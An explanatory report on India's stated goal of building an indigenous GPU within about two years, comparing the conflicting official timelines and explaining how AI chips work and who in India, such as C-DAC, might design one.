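# India's plan to develop its own GPU within two years

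## What India announced, and the dates it had given before

India's government wants the country to develop its own graphics processing unit (GPU) by about the end of 2028. A GPU is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Engineers first built GPUs to draw the images in video games, but they also suit artificial intelligence, both for training, which sets a model's parameters, and for inference, which runs the finished model to produce answers. India already uses many GPUs, but it gets them from foreign suppliers. The IndiaAI Mission, a programme that gives Indian researchers and firms subsidised access to GPUs, had more than 45,000 in its shared pool as of June 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office.

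S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), gave the target in an interview published on 4 November 2026 by ETGovernment, an Indian news site on public administration. MeitY runs India's AI and chip programmes. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* quotes him as saying the government would "target the development of an indigenous GPU chip". He said the project would need about 24 months and that the ministry intended to work towards it.

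That is an intention with an estimated duration, which is weaker than a promise to deliver. Five days later, the news agency IANS (2026) described it as a target of reaching "the milestone" within roughly 24 months, without specifying the milestone.

Krishnan placed the GPU under India Semiconductor Mission 2.0 (Semicon 2.0), the second phase of the state programme to build a chip industry. The government approved this phase in July 2026 with ₹1,27,500 crore (1.275 trillion rupees, roughly $13 billion). In February 2026, Krishnan had already named the design of AI chips for India as one of its key objectives, Asianet Newsable reported. In November he narrowed that objective to a GPU and gave a timeline in months.

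He also described AI as five layers: energy, accelerator chips (GPUs and other chips built to speed up AI calculations), computing infrastructure and servers, AI models, and applications. The Press Information Bureau had already published an explainer on a five-layer "AI stack" in February. The Indian companies VVDN, Kaynes and Avalon make servers, and the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), the research body under MeitY that designs processors and supercomputers, has developed a range called Rudra. But the government told Parliament that Rudra servers run on processors and accelerators from vendors such as Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and an Indian GPU would replace the foreign accelerators.

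Headlines tended to conflate the GPU with another subject of the interview, the plan to bring two Indian processor families to market. These are SHAKTI, from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, and VEGA, from C-DAC. Both use RISC-V, an open, royalty-free instruction set (the basic commands a processor can execute). Both are central processing units, the general-purpose processors that every computer has, and Krishnan did not describe either as a step in the GPU project.

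### What Krishnan left open

Krishnan named no manufacturer, chip supplier or builder, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, so both the chip's designer and its foundry are unknown. These are usually separate companies. A fabless company designs chips but owns no factory, while a foundry runs chip factories, or fabs, and makes chips to other firms' designs. Nvidia is fabless and relies on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

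Krishnan also gave no architecture, performance figure or node, according to a Chinese report of the interview, ITHome's *印度计划两年内完成自研 GPU，推动 SHAKTI、VEGA 处理器商业化*. A node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Nodes are named in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer and denser process, though the number no longer measures any part of the chip. Without a node, it is hard to know what sort of GPU the ministry has in mind. The Press Information Bureau's *DHRUV64* (2025) describes DHRUV64, designed by C-DAC, as India's first home-grown 64-bit dual-core microprocessor running at 1 GHz. That chip uses a 28 nm process, while Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs use 3 nm, according to Mint's *Inside India's quest to build a sovereign AI chip* (2026). Several generations of manufacturing lie between the two, and Krishnan's description would fit a GPU made on any of them.

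Xataka's Spanish article *India anuncia planes para desarrollar GPU nacionales en 24 meses* also lists the place of manufacture and the date of sale as unknown. None of these reports mentions a budget for the GPU.

The word "develop" is ambiguous, because a chip project passes several points at which its backers could fairly say that they had developed a chip. The earliest is tape-out, when the designers send the finished design to the foundry but do not yet know whether the chip works. In an Indian case from February 2026, Razdan (2026) reported in *Fabless Startup Aheesa Tapes Out First Indian RISC-V Network SoC* that the fabless startup Aheesa Digital Innovations had completed the tape-out of a 28 nm chip for fibre broadband equipment, with the Taiwanese foundry UMC doing the manufacturing.

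The company learns whether the chip works when the foundry sends back samples and engineers test them, and the chip might also be called "developed" at that point. Putting a product on sale takes longer still, because it requires volume manufacturing, servers that take the chip, software and buyers. Krishnan's 24 months run out in November 2028. The date when anyone in India could use the GPU shifts by a year or more depending on whether that deadline is for a tape-out, a working sample or a product.

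At a startup conference in Delhi on 3 December 2026, Krishnan distinguished between developing a chip and turning it into a product. Without the second step, he said, "you're stuck with just a chip which doesn't have an application", as EdexLive reported in *Startups key to India's AI and chip development push* (2026). He was speaking about startups' chips in general, but given that distinction, he probably meant a working chip, rather than one customers can order, when he spoke of a "GPU chip" a month earlier. This inference rests on two phrases, so it would be weak evidence against the ministry if it later claimed success on the basis of a tape-out.

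### The earlier dates

Other dates had been given for almost two years before Krishnan said 24 months. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced a rule on global access to advanced AI chips that put India among the countries with limited access to Nvidia's GPUs. The limit was 50,000 a year, according to Mint. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. MeitY had begun to discuss an Indian AI chip a few months before the rule was announced. The first public date also came in January 2025, when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, told the television channel CNBC-TV18 at Davos that India was exploring the possibility of its own GPU within three to five years (Storyboard18, 2025).

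By 4 February, Vaishnaw had said that the government was weighing three options for developing the GPU, according to Business Standard's *India's local foundational AI platform expected in 10 months, says Vaishnaw* (2025). All three involved building on an existing chipset, either open-source or licensed. "India's own GPU" could therefore contain a good deal of design work done by others.

A day later, *India Gets Cracking on AI Chip, Plans Rollout by '27* (Das, 2025), an article in the business daily Mint, described a different project. It cited three unnamed senior officials on an AI chip that India would develop from the ground up, with 2027 as a tentative date for making it in an Indian fab. In March, Vaishnaw shortened his own estimate to three to four years, according to the state broadcaster's report, *Indigenous GPU at the lowest cost to be developed* (News On AIR, 2025). But the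 Press Information Bureau gave three to five years in a backgrounder that same month, and again in a factsheet in August 2025.

The first technical detail came in June 2025. *India Eyes 2030 Date for Top-End GPU Line* (Das, 2025) cited four unnamed officials who said C-DAC engineers in Bengaluru had the task of designing a 2 nm GPU from scratch by 2030. Outlook Business' *India Fast‑Tracks Homegrown 2nm GPU to Rival Nvidia, Targets 2030 Launch* quoted a C-DAC official who spoke of deploying the chips in C-DAC's own cloud servers by that year. In August 2026, an unnamed official gave Mint an internal schedule with a production-ready chip in 2029 and the start of deployment by 2030. Another date for a C-DAC chip, mid-2028, followed in late November 2026, after Krishnan's interview.

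| Date given | Speaker and source | Milestone | When it would fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Vaishnaw, in Storyboard18 | India's own GPU, as a possibility, in 3 to 5 years | January 2028 to January 2030 |
| 4 February 2025 | Vaishnaw, in Business Standard | Own GPU, built on an open-source or licensed chipset, in 3 to 5 years | February 2028 to February 2030 |
| 5 February 2025 | Three unnamed officials, in Das | AI chip made in an Indian fab (tentative) | 2027 |
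| 6 March 2025 | Vaishnaw, in News On AIR | Own GPU developed in 3 to 4 years | March 2028 to March 2029 |
| 9 June 2025 | Four unnamed officials, in Das | 2 nm GPU built from scratch | By 2030 |
| August 2026 | Unnamed official, in Mint | C-DAC's AI chip ready for production, then deployed | 2029, then by 2030 |
| 4 November 2026 | Krishnan, in Tom's Hardware | "Development of an indigenous GPU chip" in about 24 months | About November 2028 |
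| Late November 2026 | Reported plan | C-DAC chip | Mid-2028 |

### Which dates conflict

The 2027 date matches none of the others, and it is hard to reconcile with the 2 nm chip that officials described four months later. According to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission*, Tata Electronics' fab in Gujarat, the country's first commercial one, is to make chips at nodes from 110 nm down to 28 nm. A 2 nm chip is far more advanced. Either the plan changed between February and June 2025, or the officials were talking about different chips.

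The graphics-chip analyst Jon Peddie reported another set of early dates in *India planning a GPU*. He described a government programme that planned a demonstration chip in 2025 and production by 2029. If that was C-DAC's project, the demonstration chip missed its date. The team was still deliberating over the technical plan when a Mint reporter visited in June 2025, and the first designs had entered trial manufacturing by August 2026. The 2029 production date has not changed so far.

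Krishnan's 24 months, counted from November 2026, end in November 2028. That is within the window implied by the March 2025 estimate of three to four years, which runs from March 2028 to March 2029. Xataka compared the two durations and concluded that the ambition had firmed up into about two years, but the interval got shorter mostly because time had passed. This mistake is easy to make when officials give durations instead of calendar dates. The three to five years in the August 2025 factsheet, counted from the day of issue, end seven months later than the same estimate given in January.

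Krishnan's timeline is harder to reconcile with the schedule that Mint had published three months before. If "develop" means a product that people can buy or use, the two accounts conflict, because the ministry's own laboratory did not expect to have a production-ready chip until 2029. If it means a working chip, the accounts are consistent, with a chip running in late 2028, production in 2029 and deployment by 2030. The mid-2028 date also fits if it refers to a working chip. But even under this reading, a project whose first designs were in trial manufacturing in August 2026 ought to have some samples well before November 2028, unless those designs were test pieces and not the whole chip.

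All of that assumes there is only one project, and published accounts so far don't establish whether Krishnan meant C-DAC's chip. C-DAC belongs to his ministry and is developing an AI chip, and the dates could fit. In July 2026 Vaishnaw told reporters that work on India's AI chip was on track to meet internal timelines, so it would be odd to start a second one then.

Krishnan's GPU and C-DAC's chip may, however, be separate projects. Krishnan put his GPU under Semicon 2.0, while a MeitY statement of 25 March 2026, which TelecomTalk reported, put the government's work on processors, general-purpose GPUs and accelerators under the National Supercomputing Mission. Ministries do move projects between programmes, so this difference is suggestive at most. Krishnan also spoke of the GPU as something still to be undertaken, whereas C-DAC began to assemble its team in late 2024. The two may also be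 different kinds of chip. Mint likens C-DAC's design to the chips of the American firm Groq, which are AI accelerators for inference and not GPUs, although officials and newspapers in India use "GPU" and "AI chip" almost interchangeably.

Agrani Labs, a private fabless company in Bengaluru, is another candidate alongside C-DAC. It plans to launch a data-centre GPU in 2028, and its chief executive, Dheemanth Nagaraj, expects it to be one of the country's main "sovereign providers", according to Indian Defense News' *Agrani Labs Targets 2028 Debut With Indigenous AI GPU To Challenge Nvidia* (2026). Semicon 2.0 covers design companies as well as factories, so a startup's GPU could count towards Krishnan's target.

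It is also possible that he meant a project that has no team yet. In that case, the ministry would be allowing about two years for work that its own laboratory has allowed more than four years for, from the first engineers in late 2024 to a production-ready chip in 2029.

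## What an AI GPU has to do

The main job of India's chip will be to multiply large tables of numbers, called matrices. A language model consists mostly of matrices, which hold the parameters set during training. When a user types a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers. In each layer of the model, the chip multiplies these lists by several matrices. The final result is a score for every token that could come next. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the chip runs through the whole model again for the next token.

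The chip computes each number in the new list by multiplying every number in the old list by the matching parameter in one row of the matrix and adding up the products. Each parameter therefore requires two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 billion operations per token. The rows do not depend on one another, so thousands of arithmetic units can work on them at the same time.

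### How a GPU divides the work

Nvidia's H100, for example, has 132 sections called streaming multiprocessors, each with 128 ordinary arithmetic units, or CUDA cores, for a total of 16,896 cores (Nvidia, 2022). Software divides a matrix multiplication into tiles and distributes them among the multiprocessors. Within a tile, each thread (a short sequence of instructions) computes a small part of the result.

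The multiprocessor bundles threads into groups of 32 called warps, according to the GPU Teaching Kit's *Warps and SIMD Hardware*. All 32 threads execute the same instruction at the same time on different numbers. This saves circuitry, because one control unit can direct many arithmetic units. But if some threads in a warp need the "if" branch of a program and the rest need the "else" branch, the warp runs both in turn, and part of the hardware idles each time. Mainak calls this control divergence in lecture slides at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur. Matrix multiplication has almost no branches, so the problem affects it little.

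Most of the H100's computing power for AI comes from 528 matrix units, which Nvidia calls Tensor Cores, rather than from these ordinary cores. An ordinary core multiplies one pair of numbers at a time, while a Tensor Core multiplies two small matrices and adds up the results in a single instruction, according to Nvidia's description of a later chip, Blackwell Ultra.

Chips also run faster when each number takes up fewer bits. Scientific computing traditionally uses 32 or 64 bits per number, but language models can work with far fewer. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the throughput of the H100's matrix units. Blackwell Ultra also has a 4-bit format, in which each block of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor to limit rounding errors. Nvidia says accuracy with this format often differs by less than 1% from accuracy with 8-bit numbers.

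All these units need a steady supply of numbers. Each H100 multiprocessor has 256 KB of fast memory, and all of them share another 50 MB. Across the whole chip, that adds up to about 84 MB. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 70 GB at one byte (8 bits) per parameter, so the chip can hold only about a thousandth of it at a time. The rest sits in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Nvidia's specifications list 80 GB of HBM for the H100, which the processor can read at 3.35 terabytes (TB) a second.

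When a model is too big for one chip, software can give each chip a part of every matrix. The chips then have to combine their partial results in layer after layer, and a slow connection keeps them all waiting. Nvidia therefore has its own link between GPUs, NVLink, which moves 900 GB a second in and out of each H100. Nvidia says its Rubin platform connects 72 GPUs in one rack so closely that software can treat them as a single accelerator.

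### What a core count leaves out

Reported plans for C-DAC's chip mention 32,000 cores, nearly twice as many as the H100 has. To turn such a count into a speed, one multiplies it by the operations each core performs per clock cycle and by the number of cycles per second. If a core is a single arithmetic lane, it can do one multiplication and one addition per cycle. With an assumed clock of 1.5 GHz, or 1.5 billion cycles a second, the sum is:

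32,000 × 2 × 1.5 billion = 96 trillion operations a second

Zhang's *H100 white paper* lists 16,896 cores at 1.78 GHz. From these, the formula gives 60 trillion operations a second, which matches the throughput in Zhang's table. Nvidia's final figure for the H100 is 67 trillion, which implies a clock of nearly 2 GHz.

Matrix units do nearly all the arithmetic in a language model, so a GPU's ordinary throughput is close to irrelevant for that work. The ordinary cores of Rubin, Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU, manage 130 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers, according to Nvidia's specifications. The 32,000 lanes, at 96 trillion, would have about three-quarters of that. But Rubin's matrix units reach 4,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 17,500 trillion on 8-bit ones, and the lanes would have roughly half of one percent of that 8-bit throughput. Blackwell Ultra has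 far fewer than 32,000 ordinary cores (Lockwood counts 20,480 in the full design), yet its matrix units perform 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second.

The comparison is unfair to C-DAC if each "core" does more per cycle than a single 32-bit lane. A lane might process several 8-bit numbers per cycle in place of one 32-bit number. Mint reports that C-DAC has chosen a RISC-V design, in which a core is normally a complete small processor and may contain many lanes. And if each of the 32,000 cores were a matrix unit that multiplied two four-by-four matrices per cycle, it would perform 128 operations where the lane performed two. At the same clock speed, the total would then be about 6,100 trillion operations a second, which is 64 times the total for single lanes and more than Blackwell Ultra's 8-bit rate.

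A throughput figure with a stated precision would be far more informative, but readers would also need to know whether it assumes sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips zeros arranged in a fixed pattern. Nvidia's H100 data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second with sparsity, but the rate is half that for ordinary (dense) matrices.

### Why memory limits the speed

Even a high throughput figure is a poor guide to how fast a chatbot answers. Suppose one person is using a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, on a single H100. To produce each token, the chip has to read all 70 GB from HBM, because it uses every parameter and almost none of them fit on the processor itself. At 3.35 TB a second, this takes about 21 milliseconds, so the user gets at most 48 tokens a second.

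The arithmetic takes much less time. At its dense 8-bit rate, the H100 performs 140 billion operations in about 0.07 milliseconds. Its matrix units would sit idle more than 99% of the time, so doubling their number would not speed up this user's output. Storing the parameters in a 4-bit format would help because the chip would have less to read. Nvidia estimates that 8-bit numbers take up 1.8 times as much memory as its own 4-bit format, so switching to that format would raise the ceiling to about 86 tokens a second.

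The usual remedy is batching, in which the chip reads a piece of a matrix once and applies it to the tokens of many users before fetching the next piece. If reading the parameters were the only limit on speed, each user would still get 48 tokens a second, and ten users would get 480 between them. Total output could keep rising with the number of users until the arithmetic took as long as the reading, at roughly 300 users and 14,000 tokens a second.

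Memory runs out long before that. The chip stores intermediate results for all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to process the whole conversation again for each new one. This store is called the KV cache, and users cannot share it because each has a different conversation. In a model built like Meta's Llama 2 70B, with 80 layers, a conversation of 4,000 tokens fills about 0.65 GB at one byte per number. The H100 has only 10 GB left after loading the parameters, so about 15 such conversations fit. The chip then reads nearly 80 GB to generate one token for each user, so each gets about 42 tokens a second. The total is about 630 tokens a second, 13 times what the single user got.

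These are upper limits for a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. This reduces the data read per token, though the whole model still has to be in memory somewhere.

When the chip takes in the user's question, it already has all the tokens and can process them together, so it reads each matrix once for perhaps thousands of tokens and the matrix units stay busy. Engineers call this stage prefill, and the stage that produces the answer decode. Nvidia, in its account of the Rubin architecture, describes decode as fundamentally limited by the memory system. A chip for chatbots and AI agents, which produce long answers, therefore needs fast memory at least as much as arithmetic.

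### Why training is harder

Inference only runs a model forwards. In training, the chip also has to work backwards through the layers to calculate how each parameter should change, and then update it. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for every token of text, compared with two for inference.

Training also needs more memory than inference. A common recipe uses 16 bytes per parameter to store a working copy, a more precise copy, the latest correction and two running averages of past corrections. For 70 billion parameters this comes to 1,120 GB, which would fill 14 H100s without counting intermediate results, while inference needed only one.

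Time is the bigger obstacle. Training this model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 200 years on a single H100 running at its full dense 16-bit rate. Developers spread the work over thousands of chips, each handling a different share of the text, and the chips have to combine their corrections to the model at every step. A training chip therefore needs fast links, a good network and enough reliability to run for weeks. An inference chip can do without much of this and without the higher-precision arithmetic that training needs.

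### A GPU or a chip like Groq's

Some inference chips leave out HBM too. Groq's are the best known, and Nvidia bought the company's assets for $20 billion in December 2025, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote* (2026). The current version, the Groq 3 LPU, keeps its working data in 500 MB of memory on the processor. Nvidia says the chip can read this memory at 150 TB a second, which is about 45 times as fast as the H100 reads its HBM.

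A GPU selects which group of threads to run next while the program is running. On a Groq chip, the compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for the hardware) fixes the timing of every calculation and transfer in advance. ServeTheHome (2026) describes the chip as fully deterministic, with no branching. This design delivers answers quickly and at a steady pace, even when the chip is serving few users. But it depends heavily on the compiler and is less flexible than a GPU for unfamiliar kinds of programs.

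It also takes many chips. The 70 GB model from the earlier example would need 140 of them just to hold its parameters. But if those chips worked strictly one after another, their memory would allow about 2,100 tokens a second for a single user, not counting delays from passing data between them. Nvidia sells the chips in racks of 256 that work alongside racks of Rubin GPUs. The GPUs handle prefill and the part of decode that uses the KV cache, and the Groq chips do much of the rest. Nvidia still presents the GPU as the general-purpose machine for training and inference.

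This difference matters in India because accounts of C-DAC's project describe both kinds of chip. Mint likened the design to Groq's for its low energy use and manufacturing cost, but also wrote that the chip must be on a par with Nvidia's GPUs. A Groq-like chip could match or beat a GPU at producing tokens for a few users, but could not match one at training. However, it would spare India from buying HBM, which only a few foreign companies make.

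### Nvidia's chips as a yardstick

Rubin is on sale now, and Blackwell Ultra is the generation before it. The table compares both with the H100, using figures from Nvidia's documents. Throughput is for dense matrices, in trillions of operations per second.

| | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 80 billion | 208 billion | 336 billion |
| Ordinary cores, 32-bit | 67 | 80 (standard Blackwell) | 130 |
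| Matrix units, 8-bit | 1,979 | 5,000 | 17,500 |
| Matrix units, 4-bit | No 4-bit format | 15,000 | 35,000 |
| HBM capacity | 80 GB | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth per GPU | 0.9 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3 TB/s |

Nvidia first advertised higher bandwidth figures for Rubin than these. Its technical posts from earlier in 2026 gave up to 22 TB a second for memory and 3.6 TB a second for NVLink. The 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations a second in its publicity also depend on sparsity.

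Ordinary throughput has less than doubled from the H100 to Rubin, while 8-bit matrix throughput has grown almost ninefold. Memory capacity has grown 3.6 times, but with the 70 GB model loaded, Rubin has room for about 330 conversations of 4,000 tokens, compared with 15 on the H100. With both chips full, Rubin's memory could deliver about 22,000 tokens a second in total, 35 times the H100's 630, with less than six times the bandwidth.

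An Indian GPU that arrived in late 2028 would compete with newer chips than these. Jon Peddie Research reports that Rubin Ultra is due in 2027, in racks of 144 GPUs, and an architecture called Feynman in 2028. Nvidia showed a Rubin Ultra system with 1 TB of HBM at its 2026 developer conference, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA updates roadmap, with new details on its next-gen GPU 'Feynman'*. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* reports that Nvidia plans to make NVLink optical in the Feynman generation. These dates may slip, but a chip designed to match today's Rubin would probably still be at least one generation behind when it arrived.

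### Three levels of ambition

The least ambitious chip that would satisfy Krishnan's wish for "a GPU chip of our own", as Tom's Hardware quotes it, is a small graphics processor for embedded displays, which would not have to match any of this. In September 2026, researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi demonstrated what ETV Bharat's *IIT Delhi Researchers Build India's First Indigenous Micro GPU* (2026) calls the country's first working micro-GPU. Two master's students led the project. Their design can draw the screens of e-rickshaw dashboards, e-book readers and navigation terminals for small fishing boats. So far it runs on an FPGA, an off-the-shelf chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and the team hopes to make a proof of concept at 65 nm. A chip like this is a GPU in the original sense, but it has no role in running large language models.

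A mid-range inference chip would be much more useful for AI. It would need matrix units for 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, and either tens of gigabytes of fast memory or many chips working together, as Groq's do. One existing example is the H100 NVL, an air-cooled card with 94 GB of HBM that Nvidia markets for models of up to 70 billion parameters. An Indian chip that equalled the H100 in late 2028 would come more than six years after Nvidia announced the H100. It would probably use more electricity per token than its newest rivals, but it could still run a capable model for a government department. C-DAC's chip is meant for similar uses. Mint lists its intended users as universities, research and local data centres for public services. An "inference" rating does not guarantee this level of capability, since the Indian startup Mindgrove also rates its forthcoming 28 nm Vision chip for AI inference.

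A frontier training chip is the hardest of the three. It would have to compete with Feynman on matrix throughput, memory and links, and work in very large numbers. For example, a national AI system that Nvidia is building in Japan with Noetra Corp. will have 27,500 Rubin GPUs. Among the Indian projects, Agrani Labs' planned high-performance GPU for data centres comes closest to this. But even if a chip matched the specifications of Nvidia's, it would be proven only after several thousand of them had completed a training run together.

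## Who in India might design the chip

C-DAC, the ministry's own laboratory, is the most obvious candidate. The government set it up in March 1988, after the United States had refused to sell India a supercomputer. According to Mint, C-DAC had built India's first supercomputer, the PARAM 8000, by August 1991. That machine ran on processors from the British company Inmos, and C-DAC's current Rudra servers also run on imported chips. Most of C-DAC's experience is therefore in building computers around other companies' processors. It has run MeitY's programme to design Indian processors only since August 2017.

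Officials told Mint that the ministry chose C-DAC for its experience in both areas. One called C-DAC "the sole body with the expertise and know-how to create strategic chips". The official also spoke of "our engineers", so this was probably an insider's opinion, and private chip companies in India might well dispute it.

The AI chip team formed in late 2024, with nearly 30 engineers, most of them in Bengaluru. The team has chosen RISC-V for the chip's cores and a 2 nm manufacturing process, one generation ahead of the process Nvidia uses for Rubin. RISC-V is only an instruction set, so the team still has to design the circuits that execute its instructions. RISC-V also doesn't cover the links to fast memory and to other chips.

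The designs in trial manufacturing by August 2026 were probably small test chips with a few cores or a memory circuit. Chip designers often send these to a foundry first to see how a new process behaves. Thirty engineers could plausibly have got that far in under two years, but it would be surprising if they had finished a complete 2 nm processor in that time.

The goal also seems to have narrowed. In June 2025, officials told Mint that the GPU would match the best AI training chips in use in 2030 and cost up to 50% less than Nvidia's. C-DAC would supply it on a board with memory and networking parts, and Indian researchers and startups would use it to make their own models. One official promised an early preview by the end of 2025. In August 2026, Mint compared the chip with Groq's, which are for inference. The comparison may have been only about energy use and cost. But the local data centres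 and other users that Mint listed that year also mostly need inference, so the team may well have dropped or postponed support for training.

### The plan from November 2026

According to the late November 2026 account of its plans, C-DAC plans to have a smaller version for desktop computers, with 30-plus cores, by mid-2027, a year before the 32,000-core chip. C-DAC is also looking for private partners and has two software tools for the project, Chakra and Paras. These details are second-hand and deserve less weight than Mint's, which came from officials who knew the project.

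The November account mentions test hardware, whereas Mint reported trial manufacturing in August. Both could refer to the same work, with samples having come back from the foundry in the meantime. But "test hardware" could also mean FPGAs, the reconfigurable chips that IIT Delhi's students used for their micro-GPU, and testing a design on those doesn't involve a foundry. Engineers can use an FPGA to check that a core's logic is correct, but it runs much more slowly than a finished chip, and they learn little from it about power consumption or how a 2 nm process behaves. If C-DAC has only FPGAs, the project is less advanced than it looked in August.

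The desktop version's cores must be larger than single arithmetic lanes, and are presumably complete RISC-V processors with several lanes each. Thirty single lanes at 1.5 GHz would be too slow to be useful, because they would perform only 90 billion operations a second, about a tenth of what an ordinary eight-core desktop processor can do.

But 32,000 complete processors are unlikely to fit on one chip. The American company Esperanto once built an AI chip with about 1,090 small RISC-V cores, and it took 24 billion transistors, or 22 million per core. At that rate, 32,000 cores would need about 700 billion transistors, more than twice as many as Rubin has. So either "core" means different things in the two versions, or the larger number is for a whole machine. If the desktop chip has 32 cores, a thousand of those chips would have 32,000 cores. C-DAC builds supercomputers, so it might well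 describe its plans that way, but this is a guess.

It is also unclear whether Mint and the November account describe the same chip. A desktop processor does not fit easily with Mint's list of users, and C-DAC is developing other unnamed chips, though Mint could not determine how many. The desktop version might come from C-DAC's line of general-purpose processors and have little to do with the AI chip. Still, the two seem more likely to be stages of a single project, since making a small chip a year before a large one would let the engineers test a few dozen cores before copying them by the thousand.

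The search for partners makes sense under either interpretation, because thirty engineers are enough to work out an architecture, but turning it into a layout that a foundry can make at 2 nm takes many more people. C-DAC hired outside companies for that kind of work on an earlier processor.

### C-DAC's earlier processors

The processors that C-DAC has finished are far simpler than an AI chip. Its VEGA family consists of cores, which other designers can build into their own chips. A 32-bit processor at the small end runs at up to 100 MHz and suits sensors and wearables, according to Tom's Hardware. Most of the larger ones can run Linux. In an interview with Electronics For You, the developers said they had demonstrated person and object detection on the processors. For such tasks the chips use TensorFlow Lite and an even smaller variant, which are versions of Google's AI software for phones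 and tiny devices. The models they run are thousands of times smaller than a chatbot's.

C-DAC has also turned its cores into complete chips under the government's Digital India RISC-V programme. The Silterra fab in Malaysia made the first, THEJAS32, and the government's Semiconductor Laboratory in Mohali made the second, THEJAS64, according to the Press Information Bureau. Vaishnaw launched THEJAS64 in January 2025, according to C-DAC's list of press coverage. The chip is for industrial automation. The Mohali fab uses a 180 nm process, which leading chipmakers introduced around 1999.

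DHRUV64, the 28 nm chip with two cores at 1 GHz, followed in December 2025. The Press Information Bureau recommends it for 5G equipment, cars, consumer electronics and industrial automation, while Mint mentions smart meters and low-voltage sensors. If each core does one multiplication and one addition per cycle, DHRUV64 performs 4 billion operations a second, and the H100's ordinary cores perform nearly 17,000 times as many.

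Accounts of the next chip, Dhanush64, conflict. Mint wrote in August 2026 that C-DAC had already built it, but the Press Information Bureau said in December 2025 that it was under development, along with a successor called Dhanush64+. The official account is probably safer to rely on, unless C-DAC finished the chip in the eight months between the two reports.

The best evidence for the quality of C-DAC's work is that the startup Aheesa used C-DAC's VEGA processor core in a commercial design, a 28 nm broadband chip that taped out in early 2026 and worked at the first attempt. Aheesa judged both VEGA and SHAKTI suitable and picked VEGA because its engineers knew it better, according to Indian Defense News' *Aheesa Tapes Out India’s First RISC-V Broadband Network SoC In Early 2026* (2026). MeitY announced the chip's success on 15 August 2026, and Aheesa now aims for a production tape-out in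 2027, as reported in IANS's *DLI-backed Aheesa advances indigenous semiconductor design with VIHAAN chip* (2026).

Some of this experience carries over to the AI chip, because C-DAC's engineers know how to design a RISC-V core, check its logic and get software to run on it. But none of their chips has HBM, matrix units or thousands of cores that share the same memory, or has to get rid of hundreds of watts of heat. DHRUV64 is therefore little evidence of whether C-DAC can design a chip that does.

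### The delays to AUM

AUM is more informative because it is C-DAC's only earlier project of similar difficulty. It is a supercomputer CPU with up to 96 cores, which C-DAC presented in 2023. TSMC was to make the chip at 5 nm, and it was to reach the market as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *India Chooses Arm's Neoverse for National Chip Design Push*. C-DAC chose the Neoverse V1 core from Arm instead of designing its own. Arm is a British company that licenses design IP, or reusable blocks of chip design. Amazon uses the same core in one of its server chips.

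C-DAC wanted AUM's memory to be unusually fast relative to its arithmetic, The Next Platform reported. Japan's K computer could read 0.5 bytes from memory for every operation, and its successor, Fugaku, only 0.38. On a test that depends heavily on memory, the K computer reached 5.2% of its peak performance and Fugaku 3%. C-DAC therefore aimed for more than 0.5 bytes per operation and planned to combine HBM with ordinary memory. The H100 can read about 0.05 bytes for each 32-bit operation of its ordinary cores. The same priority would suit a chip for language models, but at the time C-DAC wanted to avoid GPUs and other accelerators. It was assembling its AI chip team about a year and a half later.

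In July 2024, when AUM should have been nearly ready, C-DAC announced that the Indian firm MosChip and Japan's Socionext would help design it, with an Indian startup, Keenheads Technologies, as programme manager. By then C-DAC had switched to a newer Arm core, the Neoverse V2, according to MosChip (2024). Krishnan, already the ministry's top civil servant, said in the same announcement that the government was "aiming to develop" the processor, but the partners gave no delivery date.

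Two years later, the National Supercomputing Mission's *NSM Conclave 2026* (2026), the programme for a government supercomputing conference, listed AUM in a session on "success stories", along with Rudra servers and cooling systems. Yet no tape-out or working sample of AUM seems to have become public, and the chip is already about two years late.

This is a bad sign for the AI chip, because AUM should have been easier. Arm supplied finished cores, two experienced companies joined the design work, and 5 nm was already a mature process by 2024. For the AI chip, C-DAC wants its own architecture on a much newer process.

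AUM's delay may be partly due to causes other than the engineers' ability. The switch to the V2 core would have forced them to redo much of their work, and C-DAC, as a research body, may have had to wait for funds or contract approval. AUM also gives C-DAC practice with HBM and advanced packaging, both of which a large AI chip may need. But that practice is worth much less until a foundry has made AUM and engineers have found its faults.

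### SHAKTI and its 7 nm successor

The Indian Institute of Technology Madras has worked on its SHAKTI processors since 2013, four years longer than C-DAC has run the microprocessor programme. Intel made early SHAKTI chips for the institute on a 22 nm process in 2018. The designs are open, so a startup can develop them further. The government lists space and defence among their uses.

In October 2025 Vaishnaw announced that the institute was developing a 7 nm processor for servers in finance, communications and defence. The Press Information Bureau's *Powering Next-Generation Technology* (2025) presents it as India's entry into advanced chip design and lists AI among the technologies it would support, but gives no completion date. The claim of an "entry" is hard to reconcile with AUM, which was already a 5 nm design, unless one counts only chips with Indian cores.

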